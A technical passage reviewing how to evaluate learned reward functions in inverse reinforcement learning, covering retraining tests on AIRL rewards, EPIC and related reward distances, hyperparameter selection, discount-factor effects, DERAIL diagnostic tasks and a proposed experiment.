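Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran these tests on four learned rewards in the maze task from the AIRL experiments, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a target. Two of the rewards came from AIRL, one was fitted directly to the true reward's values, and one was learned from comparisons between short trajectories. The researchers then trained fresh policies on each reward, nine times in the original maze and nine with the wall moved. The table gives the average true return, where values closer to zero are better.

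| Reward | AIRL's own policy | Fresh policy | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true reward | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but the rewards it learned couldn't be used to train a new policy, even in the same maze. The training algorithm wasn't the cause, because it worked with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the movements AIRL's own policy made, but not for the different movements a new policy makes early in training.

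In the 2017 experiments with AIRL, the state-only reward did train new policies in a similar maze. Gleave and colleagues' result shows that a good imitation score can hide a failure on this test, but not that AIRL always fails it, because they used a different implementation with mostly default settings.

A newly trained policy can also fail when the reward is correct. With the goal 20 cells away on the line, for example, an agent could fail to learn from the true arrival reward. Training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget exposes this problem. If that agent fails too, the test provides little evidence about the learned reward. On a small task, calculating the best policy exactly avoids the problem.

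Changing the task can reveal errors that retraining misses. For example, an extra reward of 1.5 for each entry into cell −2 is harmless on the six-step line but misleads the agent in longer episodes.

### Average return and success rate

Agents with the same average return can succeed at different rates. Under the step cost, an expert that always steps left first has a return of −5 and reaches the goal every time. An agent that goes straight to the goal in a third of episodes and never reaches it in the rest also averages −5. Gui and Doshi reported only average returns for the assistive tasks, so their results can't distinguish between cases like these.

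Success rate is easier to interpret, but it requires many episodes. If an agent succeeds in 54% of $n$ episodes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{n}}$$

which is 7 percentage points for 50 episodes and 5 for 100. With 50 episodes per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 10 points, so 54% against 70% would be fairly weak evidence that one is better.

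This formula covers only random variation between episodes. Suppose someone trains a method five times, and three of the policies succeed in 90% of episodes while the other two never succeed. The average is again 54%, but the standard error across training runs is 22 points, and testing each policy on more episodes hardly reduces it. A useful report therefore gives the success rate of every training run.

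Success rate also doesn't measure differences among failures or among successes. A bathing robot that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that does nothing, and a robot that reaches its goal by a long detour counts the same as one that goes directly. Reporting the time taken in successful episodes and the amount completed in failed ones captures some of these differences.

### Comparing two rewards directly

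On a benchmark, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it without training any policy. The numbers themselves can't be compared, since potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant change them without changing optimal behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

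$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If shaping makes the step from $s$ to $s'$ look better, it changes the averages in the brackets by the opposite amount, and the two cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

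$$D(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for rewards with no correlation.

For the line, we use the 11 cells from −6 to 4, where a step left from cell −6 has no effect, and set $\gamma = 0.99$. We draw $S$ and $S'$ uniformly from these cells. A jump from a non-goal cell to a random cell lands in the goal, cell 4, with probability 1/11, so the arrival reward averages 0.091 from non-goal cells and 0 from the goal. In standard form, the step into the goal gets 0.83 and every other step gets about −0.08.

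Shaping with minus the distance to the goal as the potential adds $0.99 \times (-3) + 4 = 1.03$ to the reward for the step from cell 0 to cell 1. The average terms change by −1.03, which cancels this addition. The changes also cancel on every other step, so the shaped and original rewards have the same standard form and the distance between the two rewards is 0.

A constant reward becomes 0 everywhere in standard form, so its distance from the arrival reward is undefined because correlation requires variation. A constant plus a little unrelated noise would usually have a distance near 0.71. The next table gives EPIC distances from the arrival reward, with all 22 combinations of cell and action weighted equally.

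| Reward | Distance from the arrival reward |
|---|---|
| Arrival reward plus shaping | 0 |
| Step cost | 0.47 |
| Distance reward | 0.58 |
| Progress reward | 0.58 |
| Constant reward | Undefined |

The distance and progress rewards have the same value because, with discounting, the progress reward equals 0.01 times the distance reward plus shaping.

All four rewards with a defined distance send a discounting agent straight to the goal if there is no time limit, so a large EPIC distance doesn't mean the learned reward is useless in this task. EPIC distance also covers environments with other dynamics. If the agent could leave cell 4, the arrival reward would encourage it to step out and back in repeatedly, while the step cost would encourage it to stay. That difference matters only to someone who plans to reuse the reward elsewhere.

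EPIC's treatment of constants also assumes that a constant can't affect behaviour, which isn't true if arrival ends the episode.

A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. For the arrival reward on the line, $K$ is 22 and the size is 0.21, taken as a root mean square over the covered transitions. The bound is then about 7,500 times the distance. Since the agent can't lose more than 1, the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.0001. In practice, EPIC is more useful for ranking learned rewards than for guaranteeing that one is safe to use.

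### Which transitions to compare

When almost all true rewards are zero, a few transitions determine the correlation, so the distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are compared. For example, the reward that gives 5 for reaching the goal and 1.5 for entering cell −2 has a distance of 0 from the true reward if the comparison covers only the expert's direct route, because the expert never goes near cell −2. The distance is 0.20 if every cell and action counts equally, and 0.30 if the transitions come from a random policy, which enters cell −2 about six times as often as it reaches the goal.

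However, a random policy isn't always a good choice. If the goal is 20 cells away, a sample of 32,768 transitions, the number Gleave and colleagues used, would contain no arrivals at the goal about 81% of the time. The true reward would then look constant, and the distance would be undefined.

Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in their maze. They designed a bad reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward for three sources of transitions.

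| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's transitions, but new policies trained on it averaged −30.4. The mixture revealed this flaw because the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall and the random actions then led it away from the goal. The four learned rewards ranked in the same order in all three columns. But when Gleave and colleagues restricted the transitions to a small square that excluded the goal, the reward fitted to the true reward had a distance of 0.71 and looked worse than AIRL's state-action reward, at 0.56.

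The transitions for a goal-based task should therefore include arrivals at the goal, near misses, and moves through places that neither the expert nor the learner normally visits. Reporting a separate distance for each group would prevent thousands of uneventful steps from hiding an error at the goal.

EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that can't occur. On the line, only 21 of the 121 pairs of cells are possible transitions, but the standard form of EPIC averages over all 121. A network trained on real movements may give arbitrary values for the impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raised this objection and introduced DARD, which uses a model of the environment to concentrate on transitions that are possible or nearly possible.

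*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) explains that these distances give lower and upper bounds on the return an agent could lose in the worst case. But the most accurate versions require value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as finding a policy.

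Nyanhongo and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that a data set often contains only a small share of the possible transitions. They call this transition sparsity, and it is unrelated to how often the reward is zero. In an example with eight states, they applied 1,000 random shapings to the same reward. EPIC's standard form should have stayed the same, and it did when the data included every transition. But its value for one transition had a standard deviation across the shapings of 2.8 when 33% of transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing, while the unshaped reward was 1.

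The paper's proposed distance, SRRD, adds further averages based on the transitions in the data. On two 20-by-20 grid tasks, SRRD needed fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies of the same reward. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC performed almost as badly as a plain correlation with no correction for shaping.

They also tested the distances on data from robomimic, the collection of robot demonstrations. A classifier predicted which agent a reward sample came from by using each distance to find the most similar samples. For the sparse reward for completing the task, its accuracy was 82.4% with SRRD, 80.3% with EPIC, 79.5% with DARD and 78.2% with a plain correlation. For rewards learned by AIRL, the figures were 91.8%, 87.1%, 86.3% and 85.9%, in the same order. This is evidence that SRRD can be used to tell agents apart, but it doesn't show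 whether any of these rewards could train a robot.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Reward-inference methods have many settings, such as the learning rate and discriminator size, and their performance can change a lot during training. Researchers often choose the settings and saved model that score highest on the true reward, which the method is supposed to infer. But anyone who can measure that reward for every candidate model could train on it directly.

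*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each combination of settings ten times during training, with ten episodes each time. It used a program to search for the settings with the highest average reward at any of the ten evaluations. The paper chose the settings on a version of the task without noise, but also compared the methods under low and high noise.

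Taking the best of several evaluations also inflates the score. If a policy's true success rate stays at 50%, the best of ten such evaluations would show 74% on average. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes removes this inflation, but doesn't undo the advantage of having used the true reward to choose it.

Gleave and colleagues also used true return to choose the best of five AIRL runs, and acknowledged that this favoured AIRL. AIRL's rewards still failed to train fresh policies, so the selection makes their negative result more convincing.

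*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) is about the selection problem. A common way to select a candidate without using the true reward is to hold back some demonstrations and choose the candidate that best predicts the expert's actions in them.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used held-out expert data to choose one setting, the discount factor. They fitted a reward to 80% of the expert's data for each of 20 discount factors. They then chose the factor whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest states of the remaining 20%. Across four types of task, with ten environments each, the chosen factor worked almost as well as one picked with access to the expert's action in every state.

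That is encouraging, but the experts were deterministic and optimal. If the expert is noisy, scoring policies by how well they predict its actions can favour one that copies its mistakes. On the line, suppose the expert steps left by mistake one time in ten. A policy that makes mistakes equally often assigns the held-back actions an average log-probability of −0.33. A policy that makes a mistake one time in a hundred assigns them −0.47, so it scores worse, even though it reaches the goal in 99.9% of episodes instead of 89%. The two policies would tie if the score counted how often the expert's action differed from each policy's most likely action.

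Many goal-based tasks have a success check that could be used to choose settings instead. This is legitimate if the eventual user would also have the check, but the labels should count as part of the data. Testing 20 settings on 50 episodes each uses 1,000 success labels. A method that learns from successes and failures, such as TW-CRL, could have trained on those labels.

### When a shorter horizon helps

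Xu and colleagues studied the discount factor because it affects how easily IRL overfits. With a small $\gamma$, an agent cares mostly about immediate reward, and relatively few policies are optimal for any reward function. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become possible, so a small set of demonstrations leaves more room for error. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in value is at most

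$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \; + \; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the expert's discount factor, $\gamma$ is the one used for learning, $N$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal under $\gamma$. The first term represents overfitting and grows with $\gamma$. The second is the loss from planning less far ahead than the expert, and is zero when $\gamma = \gamma_0$.

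The bound explains why an intermediate discount factor could work best, but it is too loose to identify which one. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, the highest possible value is $100R_{\max}$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound's second term alone is $90R_{\max}$.

Xu and colleagues tried two IRL methods, one of them maximum-entropy IRL, on four types of task and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. Two types of task were grids with sparse rewards at four or six goals, and the other two had denser rewards that depended on nearby objects. For both methods and all four types of task, the best discount factor was below the true value of 0.99, so the advantage of a shorter horizon wasn't limited to one kind of reward.

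The best value was high when demonstrations were very scarce, because planning ahead helped the learner fill in unseen states. With more data, it fell as overfitting became the main problem, then rose again once there was enough data.

When the goal is distant, a short horizon changes what kind of reward the method can learn. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step is worth only about 0.000002 at the start, so the learned reward function has to give some reward on earlier steps. A new agent with a different discount factor may behave badly when trained on it, like the undiscounted agent on the line that delayed its arrival. Xu and colleagues treat the reward and the discount factor as a pair, and a retraining test should specify both.

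### Small diagnostic tasks

A complicated task can show that a method fails without revealing the cause. Freire and colleagues built DERAIL for this reason. Its tasks are small, run quickly and each test one ability or common flaw. Besides the two tasks that expose a preference for long or short episodes, it includes three that are especially relevant to goal-based rewards:

- **Branching:** The agent makes ten choices between two actions. One wrong choice leads to a dead end, and only the full correct sequence earns a reward.
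- **InitShift:** The expert starts at the root of a small tree and goes to the best leaf. The learner starts on a branch that the expert never visits.
- **NoisyObs:** The agent must reach the centre of a five-by-five grid and stay there. It receives its two coordinates along with 20 random numbers that it should ignore.

Freire and colleagues trained each method 15 times for 500,000 steps, with mostly default settings and no tuning. This avoids using the true reward to choose settings, although a method with poor defaults may look worse than it is.

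A good score on Branching is weak evidence that a learner has inferred a reward for the goal. The correct action has the same number at every choice, so a learner can solve the task by repeating that action. Methods that learn from demonstrations did well on Branching. A method that learns from comparisons between its own trajectories often did poorly, because it first had to find the goal by chance, which a random policy does in one episode out of 1,024.

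The results reversed on InitShift, where learning from comparisons was easy and every method that used demonstrations failed. Methods whose rewards depended on the action did worse than a random policy, because the expert always chose action 1 and the learner needed action 0. Methods with state-only rewards did about as well as a random policy. No method could have done reliably better from these demonstrations, because they contain no information about the two leaves that the learner can reach. A fair transfer test has to be solvable using information that demonstrations can provide.

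On DERAIL's NoisyObs task, behaviour cloning was nearly optimal, but one implementation of GAIL did much worse than two others. The noise was only in the observations, and DERAIL's demonstrations came from optimal experts, so the suite doesn't test how a method copes with slips, detours or failed episodes. Adding these one at a time to the demonstrations for a task such as Branching would be an easy first test of the claim about noisy experts.

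### An experiment that would test the claim

A full test needs one task that experts can learn under both a sparse and a dense reward. Reacher is a reasonable first choice, because Vasan and colleagues trained SAC agents on it with several rewards. Every episode should have the same length, even when the reward is a step cost, so that neither the expert nor the learner benefits from ending an episode early.

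The experiment would have four stages:

1. **Compare the experts.** Train at least 20 agents on each reward with the same algorithm. Save each agent when it first succeeds in about 90% of 1,000 test episodes, and record how long that took. Rerun the saved agents from identical starting states, with any exploration noise turned off, and measure their slips, detours and consistency.
2. **Vary the noise.** Take one expert that almost always succeeds and make several data sets of equal size from it. In one, replace single actions at random. In another, replace several actions in a row. In a third, mix in complete failed episodes. Adjust each until the success rate is 75%, and keep a clean data set for comparison.
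3. **Train the learners.** Give every method the same demonstrations, the same simulator budget and the same information for choosing its settings. Test the final saved policy instead of the best one.
4. **Retrain on the learned rewards.** Train fresh policies on each learned reward in the original task, then with targets in a part of the workspace that the demonstrations left out, and then with an arm that responds differently. Use the true sparse and dense rewards as controls, and a constant reward to check that nothing in the setup gives the goal away.

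If the experts' success rates aren't matched, a sparse-reward expert might look noisier only because it has learned less. But matching also hides any tendency of sparse rewards to produce half-trained experts, so the results should include the training times from the first stage. Comparing the experts after equal training time would measure that tendency directly.

The second stage doesn't need a separate version for each reward, because the method being tested never receives it. As with behaviour cloning, a sparse reward can make the method's task harder only by changing the expert's behaviour.

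The results would separate explanations that Gui and Doshi's comparison left mixed together:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Experts trained on the sparse reward slip or wander more at the same success rate | Sparse rewards made experts noisier on this task |
| Both groups of experts are equally clean, but the sparse group took longer to train | The risk is an expert that stops training too early |
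| Learners fail even on clean demonstrations | Expert noise isn't needed to explain the failure |
| Learners cope with clean data but fail with one kind of noise | That kind of noise causes the difficulty |
| The learner's policy succeeds, but a fresh policy fails on the learned reward and succeeds on the true dense one | The method imitates well but its reward can't train a new agent |
| Fresh policies fail on the learned reward and on the true sparse one, but not on the true dense one | The learned reward may be right but too hard to search with |
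| Fresh policies succeed only on targets like those in the demonstrations | The reward doesn't generalise to new goals |

The number of training runs limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 7 points with ten runs per method and about 3 points with forty.

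Testing whether locomotion scores predict goal-based performance would also require running the same methods on HalfCheetah demonstrations with the same kinds of noise. HalfCheetah is suitable because its episodes already have a fixed length. The noise would need to reduce the expert's return by a similar fraction on both tasks. If the methods ranked the same on both, the usual benchmarks would be more informative than Gui and Doshi suggest. If the ranking changed even with clean demonstrations, the benchmarks would be poor predictors of goal-based performance for reasons other than noise.
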